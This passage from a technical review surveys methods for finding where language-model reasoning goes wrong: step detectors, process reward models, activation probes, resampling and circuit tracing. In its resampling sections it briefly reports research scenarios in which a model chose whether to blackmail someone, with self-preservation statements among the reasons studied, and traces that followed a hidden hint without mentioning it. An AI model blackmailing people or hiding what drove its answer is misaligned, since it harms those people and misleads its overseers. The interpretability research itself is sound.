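Traces therefore contain information about correctness beyond the question's difficulty. But when a model continues from a cut trace and reaches the same answer, this shows only that the reasoning reliably leads to that answer. Continuing the false-premise tablet trace from "19 days in all", the model would probably reach €57 again.

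## Can a detector find the step where the reasoning went wrong?

Strong language models can often find the first mistake in a mathematical solution of five to ten steps. The evidence is weaker for longer traces, where probes detect wrong steps well above chance but miss many early errors and flag some correct steps.

### Why locating an error is harder than detecting one

A detector that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags each correct step with probability f, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound trace of n steps is

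1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would flag 39.5% of sound 50-step traces (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and one with a rate of 5% would flag 92.3%. To flag only 5% of them, a detector would need a rate of about 0.1% per step. These calculations assume that false alarms are independent, but false alarms probably cluster in a few traces to some extent, which would reduce the share of sound traces flagged.

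False alarms make it harder to locate real errors. Suppose the first mistake is at step 26 and the detector always flags it. The detector still points to the wrong place if it flags any of the 25 correct steps before that. It locates the mistake correctly 77.8% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate, and 27.7% of the time with a 5% rate.

The way an error affects later steps can also make it hard to locate. In the false-premise tablet trace, a detector that looks for false results could flag almost any step, although only the first introduces a mistake. In the corrected trace, the mistake doesn't affect the answer, so a detector that works backwards from a wrong answer would miss it.

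A mistake may also look acceptable until a later step exposes it. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore check both whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it gives a valid basis for the next step. They prove that adding the second check can make the first alarm earlier but never later, and that the first check alone can't always raise the alarm that early.

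The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. An earlier alarm isn't always more accurate, though. Suppose a reasoning trace about tablets correctly reaches "20 days in all" and then continues "one extra to start with: 21 tablets". The forward check rejects the second step, which is the faulty one. The backward-looking check flags the first, because 20 days is no basis for 21 tablets. The paper's method, PRO, deals with this by splitting the two steps into smaller pieces, checking them again, and then having a language model compare possible sources of the error.

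### What counts as a wrong step

Tests of step-level detectors differ in how they treat a valid step that rests on a false premise. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, introduced REVEAL, which labels factual support and logic separately. One of their examples compares the populations of two states:

- Texas has 39.53 million people.
- California has 39.24 million people.
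- Therefore Texas has the larger population.

The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so REVEAL marks its logic as correct. For factual claims, annotators compared the step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs.

REVEAL's main set has 1,002 answers from three older language models, with an average of only 3.4 steps each. Factual problems were more common than logical ones, with 77.3% of the answers containing a step without full support and 18.5% containing a logically incorrect step. But unsupported steps weren't always false, since 21 of the 40 that Jacovi and colleagues examined were true.

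Annotators often disagreed about the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.49 for factual support and 0.46 for logic. Jacovi and colleagues moved the 18% of answers with the least agreement into a separate set, so the main set leaves out the most ambiguous cases.

The first detectors tested on REVEAL were better at checking evidence than logic. A model trained to recognise whether one text supports another had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 88.4% on evidence but only 47.3% on logic. The best macro-F1 on logic was 77.6%, from Google's PaLM 2. These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 or earlier.

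Checking steps separately also improved the verdict on the whole answer. PaLM 2 scored 61.9% when it judged each answer as a whole and 76.4% when the verdict combined its judgements of the steps. This is consistent with the false-alarm arithmetic because the answers were short and about 80% of them were wrong, which left few sound answers to reject by mistake.

*ProcessBench* labels only the first wrong step in a solution. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and gave them reference solutions. They kept a label only if three of at most five annotators agreed, and so discarded about 30% of the solutions. The discarded solutions may include some of the hardest cases.

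*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built from frontier models' answers to recent olympiad problems, has the strictest rule, counting a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or relies on an earlier one. In the false-premise tablet trace, the step "20th to 28th: 9 days" is logically correct under REVEAL's rule, unlabelled under *ProcessBench*'s and wrong under *Hard2Verify*'s.

### Process reward models and critics

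*ProcessBench* reports results for both process reward models and critics, which are general language models prompted to find the first mistake. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions where the detector identifies exactly the right step and the share of error-free solutions it accepts, so a detector that accepts every solution scores zero. Papers call this score F1, though it doesn't combine precision and recall as F1 usually does.

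Early process reward models did badly. The best public one scored 42.1%, and one that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5%. GPT-4o, used as a critic, scored 61.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9%.

Zheng and colleagues blame the way some process reward models get their training labels. Math-Shepherd, for example, labels a step by how often a model reaches the right answer when continuing from it. The labels therefore depend on which model writes the continuations. A faulty step can also get a good label if the continuations still reach the right answer.

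Newer process reward models have closed much of the gap by writing an analysis before they grade a step. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, compare several of them with older graders and critics. The last two columns of the table cover the olympiad-level set, Omni-MATH:

| Detector | Type | Average score | Flawed solutions with the right step named | Sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
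| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model | 31.5% | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 56.5% | 29.8% | 86.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | Process reward model with written analysis | 74.3% | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model with written analysis | 75.8% | 72.5% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Critic | 58.0% | 28.2% | 90.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 71.5% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
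| o1-mini | Critic | 87.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% |

On Omni-MATH, GPRM-14B finds the error nearly as often as o1-mini, but it raises more false alarms, rejecting 21.7% of sound solutions compared with o1-mini's 8.3%.

On *ProcessBench*, GPRM-14B leads R-PRM by 5.4 points, which Zhang and colleagues report as its improvement over strong baselines, but it leads GenPRM-7B by only 1.5 points. They also list o1-mini among the models that their smaller version beats, but it does so only on another test, PRMBench. All the critics in their *ProcessBench* comparison date from 2024, so newer reasoning models may well do better than 87.9%.

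Endpoint cues explain these results less easily than they explain most results for whole traces. Of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 259 have the right final answer and 500 have a wrong one. The o1-mini model correctly located the error in 74.8% of the 759, or about 568. Even if these included all 500 solutions with wrong answers, the other 68 or so must have had right answers.

GPRM grades each step using its own verdicts on the earlier steps and the text of the later ones. In a diagnostic test by Zhang and colleagues, a grader without the later steps located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, pointed to the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With the later steps, the share of cases where it pointed to the wrong step fell to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to exploratory steps that look mistaken until later reasoning builds on them.

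GPRM uses later steps to help locate an error, so if a trace is still in progress, the model must first complete it, which takes extra computation. Locating errors also remains difficult outside mathematics. On Agent Error Bench, which covers household tasks, web shopping and general assistance, GPRM-14B found the earliest wrong step in 54.0% of cases, compared with 28.0% for directly prompted GPT-4.1.

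A critic can name the right step without understanding the mistake. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a critic pointed to the same step as the human annotators in a handshake-counting problem, but its correction gave 22 instead of 12. The paper therefore also requires the critic to correct the solution. This check is useful, but a critic could pass it by solving the problem afresh without diagnosing the original error.

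### Mistakes that a later step repairs

A test that stops at the first mistake can't measure whether a detector recognises a repair. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, model repairs explicitly. For each step t, their process reward model estimates a break probability α, the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability β, the chance that it fixes an existing error. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step t is then

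p(t) = p(t−1) · (1 − α) + [1 − p(t−1)] · β.

In the corrected tablet trace, suppose α is 0.8 at step 2, which leaves out 20 February, and β is 0.9 at step 4, which restores it. If all other values of α and β are zero, p falls from 1 to 0.2 at step 2, stays there at step 3, and rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 at step 4. Step 3, "March: 10 days", gets a low score although nothing is wrong with it, because p describes the state of the reasoning so far. A high α is what identifies the step with the mistake.

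Gan and colleagues trained the model on human step labels and on whether each solution's final answer was right. They say the annotators stopped at the first error, so the step labels show no repairs after an error. The model must therefore learn about repairs mainly from final answers. Its reported gains are in searching for better solutions and in reinforcement learning, and these gains don't directly show that it can find a wrong step.

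### Scoring steps while the model writes

In a 2026 study of streaming detection, Lu and colleagues train one probe on the model's activations to estimate whether the current step introduces an error, and another to estimate whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong. Both scores are available as soon as the step ends.

The detector represents a step by averaging its tokens' activations at one layer, with weights that rise towards the end of the step. The last token counts e ≈ 2.7 times as much as the first, because its activation can include information from all the tokens before it. The average covers only the current step, because an average over the whole trace would change less with each new step.

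The prefix probe receives the same average together with the step score. Although the paper calls the prefix signal cumulative, the probe doesn't add up earlier scores. It relies on the current activations to carry information about previous steps. Its training gives extra weight to the last step and adds a penalty when the step score s exceeds the prefix score c:

penalty = (s − c)² · s².

If s is 0.9 and c is 0.4, the penalty is 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.20. If c is higher than s, there is no penalty. The penalty should therefore make the prefix score rise quickly after a clear error, but it doesn't push the score down after a later correct step.

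Lu and colleagues describe a dataset of more than 10,000 traces with over 200,000 steps, more than 40,000 of them hallucinated. But in their statistics they list 9,900 questions and about 8,200 usable traces. The step counts add up to about 202,000, consistent with their description, and include roughly 54,000 wrong steps. The questions come from existing sets that require combining facts or solving logic puzzles.

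The table compares their step probe with SAPLMA, the older probe. The last two columns are estimates from the published accuracy and F1 (here the usual balance of precision and recall), assuming that errors were as common in the test data as in the whole dataset:

| Model | Wrong steps in the data | SAPLMA, AUROC | Streaming probe, AUROC | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
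| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 82.8% | 87.8% | About 66% | About 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 82.0% | 86.7% | About 68% | About 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13.7% | 90.9% | 93.3% | About 54% | About 1% |

The last row has the highest AUROC and the fewest false alarms, but the probe still misses nearly half the wrong steps. The distilled model's traces average 32 steps. If false alarms were independent, at a rate of 1.1% per step, the probe would flag about 31% of sound traces of that length. The same calculation gives more than 90% for the other two models.

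Early errors are the hardest to catch at a fixed threshold. On Llama, the probes caught only about a third of the wrong steps in the first third of each trace, but more than 80% of those in the last third. This is a serious weakness for locating the origin of an error, because the first step a probe flags may be a consequence of an earlier mistake that it missed.

The probe may also depend partly on wording. It reached an AUROC of 89.9% using activations from the distilled model's second layer, compared with 93.3% at the best layer. Lu and colleagues say that such early layers mainly process words rather than the truth of a statement.

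The prefix probe, which judges the reasoning so far, had AUROCs of 87% to 88%. At the last step, where its score is used to judge the answer, its AUROC was 72.7% for Llama, 81.1% for Qwen and 92.2% for the distilled model. The paper claims over 87% accuracy for both steps and prefixes, but that figure appears to be Llama's AUROC. Llama's accuracy was 80.4% for steps and 79.4% for prefixes. The paper also claims that the method correctly identifies 78% of traces, which matches Llama's accuracy at the last step. About 73% of Llama's traces have wrong answers, so flagging every trace would be about 73% accurate.

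### How reliable the step labels are

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the labels in the streaming study. It first judged whether each final answer was right, then used that verdict to guide its labelling of the steps. If the answer was wrong, it had to find where the reasoning went wrong. If the answer was right, the final prefix label had to be "correct". Lu and colleagues discarded traces that broke this rule or contained long, unexplained changes of state.

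Experts reviewed 5% of the remaining data and agreed with more than 96% of the labels. This figure isn't comparable with the much lower agreement REVEAL's annotators achieved, because the experts reviewed the data after the inconsistent traces had been removed and appear to have checked existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch. The figure also isn't corrected for chance. For the distilled model, someone who marked every step as correct would agree with about 86% of the labels.

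The labels can be wrong, as one of the paper's examples shows. In a puzzle about five golfers, step 12 of the trace is the claim that Ana can't finish below Mya if Mya is second-to-last, which is false because Ana could be last. Lu and colleagues call this a critical error, but both the step and the prefix are labeled "correct" until step 24. They present the rise in the prefix score at step 12, from 0.24 to 0.52, as an early warning, but under their own labels it counts as a false alarm.

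The answer label for the same puzzle also seems to be wrong. As printed, the puzzle states that Mya finished second-to-last and then asks which golfer finished second-to-last. The model answers Mya, but the reference answer is Dan. Unless the paper misprints the question, the model gave the right answer with muddled reasoning, and the labelling rules count that answer as wrong. One example can't show how common such mistakes are, but the expert review evidently did not remove them all.

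In another example, a trace about when Descartes lived digresses into false claims about his birthplace, then returns to the question and gives the right dates. The prefix score peaks at 0.88 and is still 0.71 at the end, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the correct answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that hallucination builds up quickly and fades slowly. The one-way penalty in training may be part of the reason.

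### Invented names and dates

Token-level labels avoid the problem of dividing a trace into steps. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. To label the training data, they had a language model check each entity with web searches. On long responses from Llama-3.3-70B, their probes reached an AUROC of 90%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy.

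The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems, although their training labels covered only entities, so they must respond to something more general than invented names. But this test labelled only the answers, so in the tablet problem a probe could pass by flagging "€57" without ever flagging "February has 28 days".

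## Can an error be traced to its source from the text alone?

The text of a trace often shows where a false claim first appears and which later claims build on it, but not whether the claim caused the wrong answer. Testing that requires changing the claim and letting the model continue. This test still uses only text, but it can take thousands of samples per trace, and it works badly when the model makes the same mistake every time.

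### A graph of claims

In their 2025 audit, Lu and colleagues attribute errors by reading the reasoning trace, which they treat as a graph of claims. An arrow runs from a claim to a later one that it supports, a reflection link joins two versions of a claim that the model revisits, and a "drop edge" marks a claim that the model abandons. They classify false knowledge as external if it came from the prompt and internal if the model supplied it. An auditor can start at a wrong answer and follow the arrows back to the first false claim.

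GPT-4o-mini annotated the traces under human supervision. It split each trace into claims, marked the false ones, and judged whether the rest of the trace accepted, corrected or rejected them. It also picked up to five key claims, meaning those whose removal or correction would significantly change the answer or the reasoning. Nobody tested these picks by removing or correcting the claims, so they were predictions based on reading the text.

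The trace about which document RFC 3866 made obsolete shows how the method works. The right answer was RFC 2596, which the header of RFC 3866, Zeilenga's *Language Tags and Ranges in the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP)* (2004), lists as the document it replaced. Lu and colleagues print an abridged version of the trace, which gives roughly this graph:

| Claim | True? | Place in the graph |
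|---|---|---|
| 1. RFC 3866 changes the Message-ID and Resent fields of emails | No | Internal knowledge; supports claims 2 and 4 |
| 2. It may have replaced RFC 822 or RFC 1036, which deal with Message-IDs | No | Guesses based on claim 1; dropped |
| 3. RFC 2822 replaced RFC 822, and RFC 5322 replaced RFC 2822 | Yes | Internal knowledge; used to rule out candidates |
| 4. Its title is "Modifications to the Message-ID and Resent-* Header Fields in the Internet Message Format" | No | Reflection on claim 1 |
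| 5. A search result shows this title and the line "Updates: 2822" | No | Invented evidence; supports claims 4 and 6 |
| 6. RFC 3866 made nothing obsolete | No | Final answer |

The error is easy to follow in the graph. The invented search result has the right month, July 2004, so a reader who checked only the date would find no mistake.

It is less clear that claim 1 caused the wrong answer. Even with the right title, the model would still have had to recall RFC 2596. If it could not, it might have given the same wrong answer or a different one. The cause may then be a fact the model failed to recall, which has no node in a graph of the text it wrote.

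The graph is more informative for Type II questions, which contain about three false statements each. The model adopted 26% of these, corrected 29% and rejected 45%. But the traces also contained an average of 5.25 false claims of the model's own, and it adopted 56% of those. In the checksum case, for example, the trace falsely places a routing header inside the data that the checksum covers, which makes the question's premise look reasonable. Lu and colleagues conclude that a false prompt can lead a model to invent supporting facts, even after it has noticed the problem.

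### More reflection in hallucinated traces

Lu and colleagues argue that reflection makes errors worse because the model becomes more confident in a false claim each time it returns to it. They express the change in confidence between two versions of a claim as

Δconf = α · f + (1 − α) · g,

where f is the influence of the preceding reasoning, g is the pull of the user's prompt, and α sets the balance between them. They assume that g grows as the claim becomes more similar to the prompt.

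They don't estimate α, f or g for any trace, and they acknowledge that their findings rest on qualitative audits, not measured confidence. The RFC 3866 case also fits the model poorly. The question correctly implies that RFC 3866 made some document obsolete, but the trace ends with the opposite conclusion. A stronger pull towards the prompt would have favoured the right one.

The main quantitative evidence is a count of reflections and doubtful wording. The rates per 1,000 tokens below come from dividing the published averages by the average trace lengths:

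| Average per trace | Type I control | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections | 4.40 | 9.33 | 7.12 |
| Hedging words, such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |
| Hesitations, such as "but wait" | 12.7 | 27.9 | 15.8 |
| Reflections per 1,000 tokens | 4.3 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 tokens | 16.4 | 26.4 | 21.9 |
| Repetitions of each key claim | 1.31 | 1.42 | 2.06 |

Type I traces contained 2.1 times as many reflections as their controls and 2.2 times as many hedging words (37.1 compared with 16.9). Lu and colleagues describe the difference in hedging words as "220% more", but the increase is 120%. Both differences are partly due to Type I traces being longer. Per token, these traces had about 1.5 times as many reflections and 1.6 times as many hedging words.

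Some of the remaining difference may come from the type of question, since "perhaps" fits an attempt to recall a document number, as in Type I, better than an explanation of a protocol, as in the controls. The Type II control would be a better comparison for the Type II traces, but the published counts omit it. The Type II control traces were slightly longer than the hallucinated Type II traces (1,254 tokens against 1,173), so a long trace does not by itself indicate hallucination.

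Even a fair comparison of counts wouldn't show that reflection causes errors, because uncertainty could cause both. Reflection also removed many errors in Type I traces, where the model corrected 42% of its own false claims and rejected another 13%. The model didn't repeat key claims much more often in Type I traces than in the controls. The evidence that repetition reinforces claims is better for Type II traces, where the model repeated each key claim about twice.

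### Correcting the first false claim

Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when someone corrects a trace. They selected 40 hallucinated traces and 30 sound ones. OpenAI's o3 model identified the first false statement in each hallucinated trace, and people checked its choice. o3 then wrote a correction in the style of the trace, with phrases such as "Hmm...", and inserted it before, at or after the false statement. The researchers cut off the rest of the trace and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continue from the correction. For the sound traces, they inserted a false statement near the beginning instead.

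Two experts compared each new trace and answer with the original. They found that the model accepted 71.8% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of cases ended in an answer without factual errors. Corrections had more effect early in the trace than late, and worked better for Type II than Type I. A falsehood inserted into a sound trace spread to the answer in one case, but in two others the model dropped it and still answered correctly.

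Lu and colleagues call the failure to recover "chain disloyalty" and interpret it as resistance to correction. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces and a much smaller model continued them, so the experiment can't show how R1 itself would respond. The smaller model may have accepted a correction but lacked the knowledge to use it. The researchers also selected the Type I questions because R1 usually got them wrong.

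The scoring was also strict, since a case counted as a failure if the new answer contained any factual error, even a newly introduced one. In a Type II case, correcting the first false statement might leave two others in the prompt.

The experiment also lacks a baseline. The experts reviewed 150 cases, which equals the number of edits (three to each of 40 traces and one to each of the other 30), so each edit apparently had only one continuation. Some answers might have changed because a different model finished the trace. Isolating the effect of the correction would require having R1 continue each trace many times with the correction, many times with an irrelevant sentence, and many times with nothing added.

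Another difficulty is that models may ignore text they would not have written themselves. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They added sentences that might discourage the model from doing so, such as expressions of doubt. Some were handwritten or came from other traces. The researchers obtained the rest by sampling the model at the point of insertion until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

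Handwritten sentences often changed the text immediately after them. In the blackmail scenario, they shifted the model's plan in 64.7% of cases, compared with 67.4% for sentences the model had produced at that point. But the handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while the model's own sentences eliminated blackmail entirely in some settings. Lu and colleagues' result is similar in that many corrections were accepted but few answers were repaired. The low repair rate could partly reflect how the researchers made the corrections, although the tasks are very different and the same explanation may not apply.

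### Measuring a step's effect by resampling

Resampling avoids handwritten edits. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the effect of a sentence Sᵢ by generating two sets of continuations, usually 100 of each. One set starts just after Sᵢ. The other starts just before it, so the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in its place. They keep the continuations in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ and compare the final answers:

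importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)].

Here A is the answer when the model continues after Sᵢ, and A′ is the answer when it writes something else instead of Sᵢ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)], which is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical.

The false-premise tablet trace gives a simple example. Suppose that after "February has 28 days", 90% of continuations end in €57 and 10% in €60. If the model starts again from the question, it writes 28 days half the time and 29 days the other half. When it writes 29, 20% of continuations still end in €57 because of counting mistakes, and 80% end in €60. The importance of the first step is

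0.2 log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.1) = 1.36 nats.

The next step is "20th to 28th: 9 days". Suppose 92% of continuations end in €57 when the model keeps this step, and 90% do when it writes a different one. The step's importance is only 0.003 nats, because the false premise has already largely determined the answer. The method therefore identifies the first step as the source, although both steps are part of the reasoning that leads to €57.

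Without the filter for meaning, the first step would seem less important. Half of the new continuations would repeat the false premise, so 55% of all the new continuations would end in €57, and the divergence would be 0.41 nats.

Bogdan and colleagues' filter uses a separate model to turn sentences into vectors, and treats two sentences as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. "February has 28 days" and "February has 29 days" differ by only one digit, so they would probably count as the same. Tracing a false number or date would require a stricter comparison.

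In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out that the divergence also doesn't show whether a step moves the model towards a particular answer, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. They instead measure a step's advantage, which is the probability of the original answer just after the step minus its probability just before. In the tablet example, this is 0.90 − 0.55 = +0.35, so the false premise raises the probability of €57 by 35 percentage points.

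Both measures require a lot of computation. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations per sentence, one trace requires about 14,400 continuations. If each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, the total is roughly 30 million tokens, or about 7,200 times the length of the original trace. Stopping once the answer is settled can reduce this total.

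Even 100 continuations give only a rough estimate of an answer's probability. When the answer appears about half the time, the estimate has a standard error of five percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of seven. A long trace will therefore contain some large differences by chance. Du and colleagues use 50 continuations per step but analyse the whole sequence together, looking for lasting shifts. They count a step as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the chance of the original answer by more than ten points.

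Resampling needs no activations or token probabilities, but it requires having the model continue from a partial trace, which a user who sees only a summary of the reasoning can't do. Using another model to write the continuations doesn't solve the problem, because the result may depend on which model is used, as with Math-Shepherd's step labels.

### Which steps change the answer

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. They found the same pattern in a smaller distilled model on the same problems.

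In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, making 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The chance of reaching 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which introduces the plan to convert the number to decimal first. That plan led to the correction, but the explanation of the leading-zero mistake doesn't appear until sentence 66.

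An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has only planned the calculation at that point and can't yet give the result. When Bogdan and colleagues used this method on all the traces, calculations appeared to matter most.

Resampling can also show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues measure how much more often a later sentence, or one like it, appears when the earlier sentence is present:

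importance(Sᵢ → Sⱼ) = P(Sⱼ appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(Sⱼ appears | Sᵢ replaced).

In one of the incorrect traces, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It gets 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. The right answer is 90, because 49 page numbers end in 4 and the model counted 48. The sentence stating the difference of 89 made the model 24 percentage points more likely to remark later that this was "quite a large difference". That remark made it 32 points more likely to go through the steps again. These links show why the model checked its work, but finding the miscount still requires checking the arithmetic.

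The importance of each type of sentence probably depends on the task. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) studied questions whose premises contradict ordinary facts and found that the reasoning depended heavily on recalled facts and expressions of uncertainty. When the model was prompted to first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, planning and calculation became more important. Recalled facts may therefore matter more in the RFC traces than they did in mathematics.

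### Errors without a single source

In some traces, no single step accounts for the wrong answer. Du and colleagues tracked the probability of the final answer through incorrect traces from Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode. In 59% of them, the wrong answer became more likely gradually, while in 24% a single step accounted for at least half the rise. Without the reasoning mode, sudden rises were more common than gradual ones. The reasoning-mode results come from one small model and exclude its longest traces.

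Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found sharper changes. They used the model's probabilities for possible answers at the end of each step, so their method is not black-box. Across several families of reasoning models, the answer often became stable in one step, well before the end of the trace, and its probability stayed the same afterward. The results don't necessarily conflict, because they measured a different probability and didn't look only at wrong answers.

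A false claim cannot be the source of an answer the model reached before making the claim. In the RFC 3866 trace, the invented search result comes near the end. The graph shows it supporting the conclusion, but the model may have reached that conclusion before inventing the result.

A hidden influence in the prompt can also spread over many steps. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. They selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied the beginning of each into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. An auditor reading such a trace might attribute the error to the model, since nothing in the trace points to the prompt.

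### Steps that return after removal

A model may restore a claim that we remove. If we replace "February has 28 days" with a plan to count the days, the next step might still be "20th to 28th: 9 days". That step assumes the same 28 days, so the answer doesn't change and the original sentence appears unimportant.

Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they must intervene before a claim stays out of the trace, and call this number the claim's resilience. They then measure importance using only the continuations in which nothing similar appears later. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions and had almost no effect on the decision, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning statements had a larger effect. The simpler measure had rated all sentence types about equally important.

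The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it selects continuations by what happens later in them. Continuations that never return to a premise may differ from the others in several ways, so the missing premise might not be the only cause of the change in answers.

### Reading compared with testing

An auditor who reads a trace and a researcher who resamples it may disagree about which steps mattered. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem, where two sentences in the trace begin with "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest an error in the setup. The first didn't change the chance of reaching the model's final answer. The second, which led the model to find a wrong sign in the coordinates of one point, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

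Du and colleagues tested how well a reader could tell such steps apart by asking language models to predict each step's advantage from the text. The main test used traces that Qwen3-1.7B had written without its reasoning mode, where only about 2% of steps were consequential. The measured advantages are noisy, so even a perfect model would not get a perfect score. The researchers estimated the highest achievable score by comparing one half of the continuations with the other. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of that maximum.

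Training helped mostly on wrong answers, where the trained judges reached an AUPR of 28% to 30% on problems similar to their training data, against a ceiling of about 60%. On correct answers, they reached 6.5% to 10%, against a ceiling of 51% to 64%. Du and colleagues suggest that part of this difference may be spurious. In incorrect traces, the step that states the answer is often consequential, so a judge can score well by picking out that step without finding the earlier mistake.

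These results make it less certain that Lu and colleagues' audit identified the right key claims, because GPT-4o-mini chose them by making the same type of prediction. The comparison isn't exact, since Du and colleagues tested different judges on mathematics, and people supervised the audit. False statements about RFCs may also be easier to connect to an answer than steps in a long calculation. Lu and colleagues could have checked the key claims by resampling from each one.

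Resampling can't replace the audit, however, because it measures how much a sentence influences the answer, not whether the sentence is true. In the base-16 problem, the most influential sentence was the one that led to the right answer. An auditor still has to identify the false claims, and resampling can then test whether they affected the result.

This combination is weakest for mistakes that the model makes every time. Du and colleagues note that a step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. Bogdan and colleagues' measure also becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten of the new sentences differ from the original. If R1 gave RFC 3866 the same false title in all 100 continuations, there would be nothing to compare. A researcher could insert the true title by hand, but an unchanged answer could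 mean either that the title didn't matter or that the model ignored the edit.

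## How does circuit tracing explain a hallucination?

If a model gives RFC 3866 the same false title in every sample, the text doesn't show why it wrote a title instead of saying it didn't know. Circuit tracing looks for the reason in the model's computation. It has produced an account of one kind of hallucination, in which the model recognises a name and this recognition suppresses the features that would otherwise make it decline to answer.

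Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute, map how the resulting model produces one output token, and test the map on the original model.

### Replacing neurons with features

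A transformer, the type of network behind these models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which process information at each position. The neurons in an MLP block are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP blocks that computes nearly the same outputs using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at once.

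In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream (the running total that passes between layers) at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

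The function JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

Substituting these features for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, but its errors compound from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local version for each prompt. They add error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the original MLP output. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

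The corrections guarantee that the local version gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach that output in the same way.

### Measuring the influence of one feature on another

With attention fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier activations. The edge weight from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

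where a(s) is the activation of the source. The factor w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from the source's output to the target's input, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Effects that pass through a third feature appear as separate edges. The sum of a feature's incoming edges is its input before the threshold.

In an invented example, a model is about to write the number of days in February 2024, and three features matter: "February", "leap year" and "say 28". The "February" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of +0.5 to "say 28", so its edge is +2.0. The "leap year" feature has a weight of −0.6 to "say 28".

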